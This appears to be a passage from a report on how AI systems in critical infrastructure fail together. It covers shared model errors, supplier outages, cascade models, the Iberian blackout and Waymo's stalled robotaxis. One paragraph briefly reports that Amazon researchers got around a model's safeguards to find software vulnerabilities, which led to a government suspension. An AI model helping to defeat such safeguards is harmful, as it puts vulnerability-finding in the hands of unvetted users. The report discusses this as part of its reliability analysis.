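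Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A buyer who picked that pair for independence would have gained almost none.

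The 60% leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not an estimate of β. It is relevant to a different safeguard, which compares two outputs and raises an alarm when they differ, and so misses identical wrong answers. Two models might give the same wrong answer less often in a plant, because a chemical dose can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question with three wrong options.

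For multimodal models, Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, comes closer to β. The study covers 17 open vision-language models from eight families and three sets of questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' results, question by question, averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. If two models each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation r, then

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

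When p is small, r is nearly equal to β. Most of the 17 models failed on roughly a fifth of the questions in the largest set. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.53, two models from different families both fail on about 12% of questions, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 62% of the time.

All 17 models were wrong on 1.1% of that set. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a hundred billion, though bad reference answers may explain some of the shared errors. Bugaud calculated that the 17 models provided about as much independent information as three independent models would. A weighted vote among all 17 scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model, and on another of the three sets the vote did slightly worse than the best model. Voting can do much worse than the best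 model when most models share a misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text-only study, found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Commercial models show a similar overlap. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, tested small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions about everyday photographs. When at least one model in a pair answered a question wrongly, both did in 32% to 37% of cases. If the two models err equally often, each also fails on about half of the questions the other gets wrong. When both were wrong, they made the same kind of error, such as a miscount, 71% to 76% of the time.

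Newer models also share errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined the failures of 24 models on visual puzzles. When at least five models failed a puzzle, typically 80% of those that failed did so for the same reason, such as misjudging which way an object faced. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) describes a puzzle that nine of ten recent models got wrong. Six of them gave the same answer, which they could reach by overlooking a change introduced in the question, though this result covers only one puzzle. Similar image encoders may explain shared visual errors. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), two model families from different developers failed the same tasks. Their language components differed, but their image encoders had a common design.

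*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), however, reports low error correlation between models with different architectures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Perhaps models differ more in their knowledge of electronics or psychology than in basic perception. Hard and ambiguous questions also raise correlations, because all the models tend to get them wrong, and a plant's daily images may be easier. Still, most of these results show an overlap between vision-language models closer to 0.5 than to 0.1. An operator who assumes that β is 0.1 because the models come from different companies is probably underestimating it.

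### Updates, outages and suspensions

A shared blind spot is present from the start but does no harm until conditions such as glare or a new type of gauge expose it. Services can also fail together when a supplier issues a faulty update, has an outage, or withdraws a model that was working well.

The best-known faulty update came from the security company CrowdStrike and did not involve an AI model's judgement. On 19 July 2024 the company sent new settings to the program that detects attacks on its customers' Windows computers, and the computers crashed, as CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges. According to SC Magazine UK, the new settings format had 21 fields, but the software that used it supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's validation program checked for 21, and nobody had run a test that would have exposed the missing value. When the detection program tried to read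 the 21st value, it read memory it should not have accessed.

In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, more than 8 million computers went into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and health care among those affected. A hospital running Falcon Sensor on both its main server and its backup could lose both at once. In the formula, β for this type of failure was close to 1. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the program's installations were back online by 24 July, five days after the outage began, and about 99% by 29 July. That was a quick recovery for millions of machines, but five days is a very long time for an emergency department. An AI supplier that replaces a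 model for all its customers at once creates the same exposure, but a worse model may be harder to notice than a crashed computer because it can keep running and give plausible answers.

A provider outage can make software unreachable without damaging it. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted the messaging app Signal, Lloyds Bank and the AI search service Perplexity, among many others, for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left the network address of a widely used database blank. Programs that needed the database couldn't find it, though its data were unharmed. A backup model doesn't help in such an outage if it runs in the same region as the main one.

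The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had nothing to do with a technical breakdown. Anthropic had released the model, its most powerful one for general use, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June the company received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the cause as a report in which Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputes that this justified a suspension, and its account is that of one party. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after it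 ended. (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down.)

Companies that reached the model through an intermediary also lost access. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said Vercel did not know whether or when access would return. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to one of them. Switching would not have helped if the cloud region hosting them had failed. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few infrastructure operators could have come to depend on it. A model that had supported a control room for a year would have been much harder to replace over a weekend, because someone would first have to test the substitute with the site's own images and instructions.

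When the model came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report but also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming work. The company redirects blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Test results from before 12 June therefore don't fully describe the service that customers got in July. For operators, handling such changes is part of keeping a deployed system within safe limits.

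### The monoculture argument and the case for sharing

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that everyone can be worse off when many adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each of them has. This happens because their errors coincide.

In a hypothetical region, ten towns could share one water-dosing model that fails on 1% of days, in all ten towns at once, or use ten different models that each fail independently on 2% of days. Sharing would halve the average number of town failures. But if the region had only enough tanker trucks to supply three towns, the shared model would leave it short of trucks about once every 100 days. With ten independent models, four or more towns would fail on the same day about once in 90 years. Real models' errors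 overlap heavily, so the advantage of using ten different models would be much smaller than this.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the dangers are smaller than critics suppose, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 argument. They say faults can be easier to find when outcomes depend on a single algorithm than on many interacting ones. They also show that if everyone shares a combination of several algorithms, the results can match or beat those of using the algorithms separately, though they doubt whether anyone could build such combinations in practice.

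The defence of shared algorithms mainly concerns hiring, and part of it rests on the number of jobs being fixed. If a shared algorithm wrongly ranks one applicant last, another applicant gets the job, so the total number of people without work stays the same. This part of the defence doesn't apply to infrastructure, because a town that loses its water doesn't free up water for its neighbours. Sharing a model can still make faults easier to find. If a thousand utilities use the same model and pool their incident reports, an error that each would see once a decade would turn up about twice a week.

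Computer security had the same debate earlier. Schneier (2010) argues in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. Schneider (2008) reports in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The experts advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed most weaknesses came from configuration mistakes, which specialists could remove once for everybody. They also warned that attackers would then turn to design flaws, which every machine would share.

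One proposed remedy was artificial diversity: randomly changing each copy of a program, without changing its function, so that an attack that works on one copy fails on the next. As the workshop report notes, the failed attack often crashes the program instead. Artificial diversity therefore protects secrets better than availability, and in a water plant a crash is already a serious failure.

Mixing AI models from several suppliers improves reliability somewhat, but each extra model needs its own tests, contracts and trained staff. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

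One well-tested model that everyone shares is probably the better choice for an assistant that drafts maintenance reports, since a failure would waste some time but do little other harm. Where simultaneous failures would exceed the emergency capacity, as with the tanker trucks, a second AI model gives only weak protection. The fixed dose range in the plant's level 1 controller shares no training data, cloud host or update channel with the model it limits, so it has a much lower β than any second model could, and it costs less.

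### What an AI bill of materials shows

Operators can't manage these risks unless they know what their systems have in common. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists the components in an AI system. A thorough one names the base model and its version, the datasets used for training and later adaptation, the software libraries, the licences, the suppliers and any outside services the system calls. It can also include a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. Thapa and colleagues list AI-BOMs among the defences against compromised supply chains.

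Such lists from the waterworks, the hospital and the railway could show that all three assistants use the same base model. On the day of a suspension or a faulty update, each operator could search its list for the affected systems instead of spending a week calling vendors. But the lists depend on what suppliers disclose. A company that sells online access to a model may not reveal its training data, and a list that gives only the model's name and version could have been the same for Fable 5 in June and July, despite the new filter.

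Even a complete bill of materials records only where a system came from, so readers can't tell from it how the system behaves. Ahmed and colleagues trained four versions of one model in the same way. The bills of materials for those versions could be identical except for the hashes, and no one could tell from a hash which version refuses a quarter of valid photographs. Two models may also fail together even if their bills of materials have no entries in common. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures.

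To measure how independent two models are, the water plant would have to run both on the same images from its own site. If the first model gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong and the second also gets 30 of those 100 wrong, β is roughly 0.3, regardless of what the two lists contain.

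## How a failure spreads from one service to another

If a city's waterworks stops, a hospital without its own well soon has to send patients elsewhere, and the hospitals that receive them fill up. Failures can spread this way through links between services even when the services share no supplier or model. Many of these links are older than computers, and AI adds some that are harder to see.

### Physical, cyber, geographic and logical dependencies

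In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sort dependencies between services into four kinds, including physical, cyber and geographic. A dependency is physical if one service needs the material output of another. For example, the water plant's pumps need electricity, and a power station may need water for cooling. A dependency is cyber if a service needs information that arrives over a network, such as readings from a distant reservoir. It is geographic if one local event can damage both services, such as a flood that washes away a bridge carrying a water main and a fibre-optic cable.

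Logical dependencies are all the other kinds, and they mostly work through human decisions, prices and rules. For instance, if a city tells people to boil their tap water, hundreds of thousands of kettles add to the load on the grid. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links, although logical ones matter too. This gap is a problem for anyone studying AI, because much of what AI does in infrastructure is influence decisions.

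### What AI adds to these links

Every input to an AI system is a cyber dependency, so a multimodal model tends to have more of them than a simple controller. Suppose the water plant's dosing model receives camera images over a mobile network, rainfall forecasts from a weather service and readings from a plant upstream. Clean water then depends partly on the mobile network and the weather service, which a map of pipes and cables wouldn't show. Multimodal models often answer confidently when an image is missing, so a fault in the mobile network might go unnoticed and lead the model to set a plausible but wrong dose instead of reporting an error.

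AI also adds automated reactions, in which one system's output triggers another without a person in between. Thapa and colleagues describe a chain that starts with false data in an AI forecast of electricity demand. The grid's software then schedules the wrong power stations, protective switches react to the resulting strain, and several systems lose power.

AI could also make failures spread faster, probably more so where human decisions used to set the pace, such as sending out tanker trucks, diverting ambulances or taking a pump out of service. Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures, which spread over hours and give operators time to respond, with AI-mediated ones, which could spread as fast as software runs. This contrast is too sharp, because power grids have collapsed within seconds without AI.

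### The expected size of a cascade

A simple branching model shows why a few extra links can matter a great deal. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. The first failure then causes λ failures in the next round, those cause λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, the expected total from one initial failure, including that failure, is 5 when λ = 0.8, 10 when λ = 0.9 and 20 when λ = 0.95. If λ reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade can continue until every service has failed.

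New automatic links could raise the average number of failures that each failure directly causes from 0.8 to 0.9 by adding one further failure for every ten. Operators would have trouble noticing the increase because most days would look the same as before. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a common assumption for such counts, the chance that a failure causes no others falls only from 45% to 41%. The change shows up in the rare large cascades, and the standard deviation of the total number of failures in a cascade rises from 10 to 30.

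Operators can also underestimate the danger by counting only failures in their own network. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes an average of 0.6 further failures in the grid and 0.3 in the phone network, and each phone failure causes 0.6 in the phone network and 0.3 in the grid. After one initial grid failure, a grid operator who ignores the phone network would expect 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 failures in total. The expected total across both networks is 10, of which 5.7 are in the grid, because phone failures cause further grid failures.

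The model's main weakness is its constant λ. In a real cascade, λ can rise as the remaining equipment comes under more strain, or fall as people and automatic controls respond.

### Two networks that need each other

The branching model doesn't map which component depends on which. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) add this map in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their example pairs a network of power stations with a network of computers that controls the stations and needs them for electricity. Each node (a station or a computer) depends on exactly one node in the other network, and the links within each network are random.

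The cascade starts when randomly chosen nodes in one network fail, and the nodes that depend on them in the other network fail too. The losses break the first network into pieces. Under the model's assumptions, only the largest piece still works, so the nodes in the smaller pieces fail, along with the nodes that depend on them in the second network. This breaks up the second network further, which causes more nodes in the first to fail. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

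Let k be the average number of links per node within a network, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the share that still work at the end. For large networks, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the probability that a surviving node is connected to the working part of one network. It is squared because the node and its partner must both be connected, each in its own network. The equation for an independent network is the same without the square.

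A single network keeps a working core as long as p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, is above 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. Two interdependent networks need p to be above about 2.46/k. With k = 4, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.61, so a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it collapses, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
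|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as the initial loss grows, which would give its operators some warning. But the pair of networks drops from about a third of its nodes to none when the initial loss grows by a fraction of a percentage point.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with very many links, lose their advantage when networks depend on each other. A single network with a few large hubs withstands random failures well because most failures hit nodes with few links. In a pair of networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

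These thresholds aren't estimates for any real grid, because the model has no backup batteries and every node fails the moment its partner does. The two modeled networks also collapse only after an initial loss of more than a third of the nodes, while real blackouts often start with much smaller losses.

### Physical flows and the benefits of links

The strongest criticism of such models is that they treat electricity as if it needed only an unbroken path. When a line fails, its current immediately moves to other lines and can overload them. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, describes such a case in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A broken wire put a 400 kV line out of service, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected drop in generation led to growing overloads elsewhere in the grid. A map of connections can't predict which lines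 will overload, because it doesn't include currents.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared three measures of how power networks respond to random failures and deliberate attacks. Two used only the map of connections, and the third was the size of the resulting blackout. They concluded that the map alone can be misleading about a network's vulnerability.

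Simple models of how failures spread can also underestimate vulnerability. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared a model in which failures spread like an infection with one that represents cascades in power systems more accurately. They found that the power grid was much more vulnerable than the infection model suggested.

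They also found that more links between power and communication networks can reduce the risk, because a link lets operators see a problem and respond to it. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), links help if a power station keeps running after it loses its control node, and do harm if the station stops. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled only the case in which the station stops.

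Links can also help by sharing load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models two networks that can each pass extra load to the other. Raising the measure of interconnection from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut by 70% the chance that a cascade would take down more than half of a network. But beyond a certain point, more links increased the risk again, partly because cascades from the other network spread more easily. This model doesn't calculate electrical flows either, so the 70% figure isn't a forecast for a real grid.

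The water plant's designers can choose whether the condition about the control node applies. If the dosing pump stops whenever the AI model fails to respond, an outage at a cloud provider stops the water treatment. If the level 1 controller instead switches to a simple rule based on the cloudiness sensor, the plant can keep running without the model and still benefit from it when it is available.

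### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some links form a loop. People and machines act on a forecast, their actions change what happens, and the results become data for the next forecast.

Suppose a company controls thousands of electric car chargers in a city. Each day it predicts that the evening's electricity demand will equal the previous evening's. It delays 0.6 MW of charging for every megawatt the forecast is above normal, and brings charging forward in the same proportion when the forecast is below normal. If something temporary raises demand to 100 MW above normal one evening, demand will be 60 MW below normal the next evening, then 36 MW above, then about 22 MW below. The swings die out because each is only 0.6 times the size of the one before.

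If a second company does the same with as many chargers, the departure on the next evening becomes −1.2x. An evening 100 MW above normal is then followed by evenings 120 MW below, 144 MW above and 173 MW below. Each system is stable and would pass a test by itself, but together they turn one unusual evening into growing swings.

People would notice this loop and stop it within a week, and real forecasts use more than one evening's data. But the arithmetic is the same if each cycle takes a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, and it doesn't depend on how the forecast is produced. AI makes such loops more likely mainly because it makes connecting a forecast to an automatic action easier.

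Failures can also spread more slowly, when a model's outputs distort the data later used to retrain it. If a model warns that a pump is about to fail and a crew replaces the pump in time, the records show a warning with no failure. A model retrained on those records may learn that the vibration it correctly flagged was harmless. And if crews photograph only the pipes that a model flags, the leaks it misses never enter the data, and its errors look rarer than they are. Operators can prevent some of this by recording why a pump was replaced and by inspecting a random sample of the pipes that the model did not flag.

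### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids shows how a cascade unfolds when automatic systems reinforce one another. Investigators did not identify AI as a cause. More than 50 million people lost power, in some parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of an expert panel's final report.

The voltage was too high, a less familiar problem than too little power. In an alternating-current grid, voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply it when they carry little current, so the voltage tends to rise when the grid is lightly loaded.

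The times and amounts below come from Power Magazine and from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings.

| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | The first of two episodes of oscillation affects mainly Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation runs across the whole European grid |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large wind and solar plants in Spain cut output by about 500 MW |
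| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last line to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

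The operators' response to the oscillations contributed to the blackout. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded and pushed the voltage up. The voltage stayed within limits until 12:32, then began to rise, and generators started to disconnect to protect themselves. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The second major disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second after the second. A branching model with a constant λ can't describe this, because every loss made further losses more likely.

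Several rules and settings made the loop stronger:

- Spanish regulations had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, at exactly the moment when the grid needed them to absorb more.
- Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left almost no margin.
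- Some generators had protection set to disconnect below the required voltage, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

The Granada transformer disconnected when the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Its protection responded to the voltage on the transformer's other side, where the normal level is 220 kV. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that many wind and solar plants connect through shared substations. When protection disconnected a shared substation, several plants were cut off at once.

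This is a real-world example of a failure that Thapa and colleagues fear from AI, in which protective systems amplify the disturbance they respond to. Each device protected its own equipment from high voltage but raised the voltage further for the rest. The emergency plans worked as intended but didn't help, because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, in which the grid's frequency falls and cutting off customers restores the balance. When voltage is too high, cutting off customers tends to raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

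But protective devices also kept the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Removing them would therefore be a poor remedy. The panel recommends checking that generators' settings match the needs of the whole grid.

The blackout also suggests that the danger of fast automation depends on whether it opposes a disturbance or adds to it, as the disconnections did. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that can absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of this capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically and having generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage, so that they absorb more when it rises.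 Both reactions would have opposed the disturbance.

The failure then disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications, and the loss of communications slowed repairs to the grid. Voice links failed at power plants and local distribution companies, though the transmission operators' systems kept working. This was a milder form of the loop that Buldyrev and colleagues describe, since the networks recovered within a day. The panel recommends that grid operators and important power plants be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without public networks.

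WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) reports that the panel couldn't explain some of the disconnections because fault recordings were missing. Small rooftop solar systems, most of which the grid's operators couldn't see, added to the problem. The panel had 49 members and legal backing, and it still had trouble reconstructing how relays and inverters behaved. Reconstructing the outputs of a few hundred AI models would be much harder if nobody had logged them.

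### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance spreads before anyone understands it. He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add interactions.

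Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They argue that AI in infrastructure is often part of a tightly coupled system, and that electricity and communications can spread a small initial failure far beyond its source. They add that AI learns from past data, which rarely include crises. A model that performs well in ordinary conditions may therefore behave unpredictably in a cascade. The paper argues from existing literature and doesn't test any system. Its argument is consistent with the experiments in which multimodal models remained confident about damaged or unfamiliar images, but those experiments didn't test models during a grid failure.

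The Iberian blackout partly supports Perrow's theory. The panel found no single cause, and none of the weaknesses would have brought down the grid alone. Safety devices spread the failure, as Perrow would have predicted. But the panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel described the remedies as technically available. It also noted that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, so some of the risks were already documented. The blackout is therefore hard to call inevitable. Perrow's theory is more useful as a reason to look for hidden interactions and loosen the coupling between systems than as a way to predict accidents.

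Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation by AI for tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds or stopping an electrical cascade, provided that it operates within fixed safety limits.

### The evidence on cascades that involve AI

Very little of the evidence so far concerns AI. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and infrastructure security and matched only 23 to the question of how failures spread between systems. They matched 157 to new capabilities for attackers and defenders, though a source could count towards several questions. They attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing and confirming such cascades. Their counts reflect what researchers have studied, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

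Particular mechanisms also have little support. Thapa and colleagues cite one work for the claim that AI speeds up cascades and two for the claim that protective AI systems can amplify a disturbance. They drew these mechanisms from the literature and ran no experiments.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which is about far larger disasters, that evidence for one step of a causal chain doesn't support the whole chain. For the false demand forecast, there is good evidence that misleading inputs can cause AI models to give wrong outputs, though most of it comes from questions about pictures, and good evidence from Spain that a strained grid can collapse within seconds. The steps in between have much less support. A forecast far from the usual range might fail an automatic check, a dispatcher might reject it, or reserve power stations might cover the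 error. Any of these would end the cascade before it reached the protective switches.

In one documented case, a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis standing in the streets, so an electricity failure spread through an AI system to traffic. A cascade that started with a wrong AI output and then brought down a second essential service would be stronger evidence for the chain that Thapa and colleagues describe, but their review gives only a hypothetical example.

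An operator can still measure part of the risk at its own site. The water plant could use a copy of its control system to cut the dosing model's inputs one at a time, then replace each with a wrong but plausible value, and record which other systems behave differently. If a false rainfall forecast changes the chemical dose, and the dose changes the plant's scheduled electricity use, the engineers have found a link to add to the map.

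## Why human backup can fail when it is most needed

Many plans for using AI in infrastructure rely on a person to step in when the system is wrong or uncertain. Such a plan can work for months and then fail in an emergency, because the same event often causes problems for hundreds of machines at once, and they all need help from the same few people. This happened to Waymo's robotaxis, which a multimodal model directly controls, when San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025.

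### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, says the significant outage began at 1:09 p.m., Smart Cities Dive reports. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's passenger services, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Remote assistants are people who respond to the cars' requests over a data link but don't steer them. The car stays where it is until someone responds, which usually happens promptly.

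Many answers came late that evening. The city gives its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The times below come from the two filings.

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
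| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
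| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

The two accounts agree fairly well from 5 p.m. onwards. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights before then, but firefighters had to move one of the cars at 2:20 p.m. This suggests that the surge in requests wasn't the only cause of trouble, though it doesn't refute Waymo's explanation, because a single blocked road could happen on any Saturday.

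Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city believes they were on hold for most of that time, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling 3,978 calls from the public, compared with 2,785 on an average day. The city identified 42 reported incidents with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

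SFMTA thinks these figures are too low because staff put their main duties ahead of record-keeping. It also acknowledges that the records don't clearly distinguish the effects of stalled cars from those of the blackout.

### How many cars stalled

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled, which is more than the number of cars there. Its figure almost certainly comes from Waymo's count of 1,593 stops, each lasting at least two minutes, in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of 1.9 stops per car.

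Reports of the city hearing on 2 March 2026 support this reading. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages, and The Voice of San Francisco quotes supervisor Bilal Mahmood as saying that Waymo's own data showed 1,593. Nobody has published the number of separate cars that stalled in the area, but it can't exceed 829.

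More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA. Waymo attributes some stops to other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because some stops happened elsewhere. The length of a stop matters more than the number of stops for an ambulance behind a stalled car, and Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

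### How a backlog grows

Suppose a requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer s. If a is larger than s, the backlog after t minutes is

B(t) = (a − s) × t

A new request then waits about B/s minutes, where B is the number of requests already waiting and s is the number staff answer per minute. Waymo's filing doesn't give the rate at which requests arrive or the rate at which staff answer them, so these numbers are hypothetical. If 50 requests arrive each minute and staff answer 35, the backlog grows by 15 a minute. After an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 26 minutes.

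The backlog also lasts longer than the surge. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the queue shrinks by 15 a minute and the staff need another hour to clear it. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, though many cars also still had to get to their depots through heavy traffic.

The formula overstates the queue because cars that are already waiting don't send new requests. Its backlog of 900 is more than the 829 cars in the area. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every 16 minutes while they are moving. They send 50 requests a minute at first, but the rate falls as cars stop. It settles at 35 a minute, when 560 cars are moving and 240 are standing still for about 7 minutes each. But the standing cars cause congestion, which can make the moving cars need help more often. If the moving cars start sending requests twice as often, 520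 cars end up waiting, for about 15 minutes each.

A company can easily miss this danger on ordinary days. If 800 cars each need help once every four hours, at unrelated times, about three requests arrive per minute, and 15 in one minute would be extremely rare. A team that can answer 15 a minute therefore seems more than large enough. But a blackout is a common-cause failure that makes the cars request help at the same time, and they all rely on the same team.

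Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. By February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo has not published how many were on duty during the blackout. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

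The hotline was supposed to be a separate way to get help, but it slowed down too. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slowdown to the same surge in requests. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

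Waymo added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Its staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to ask before crossing. The company told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

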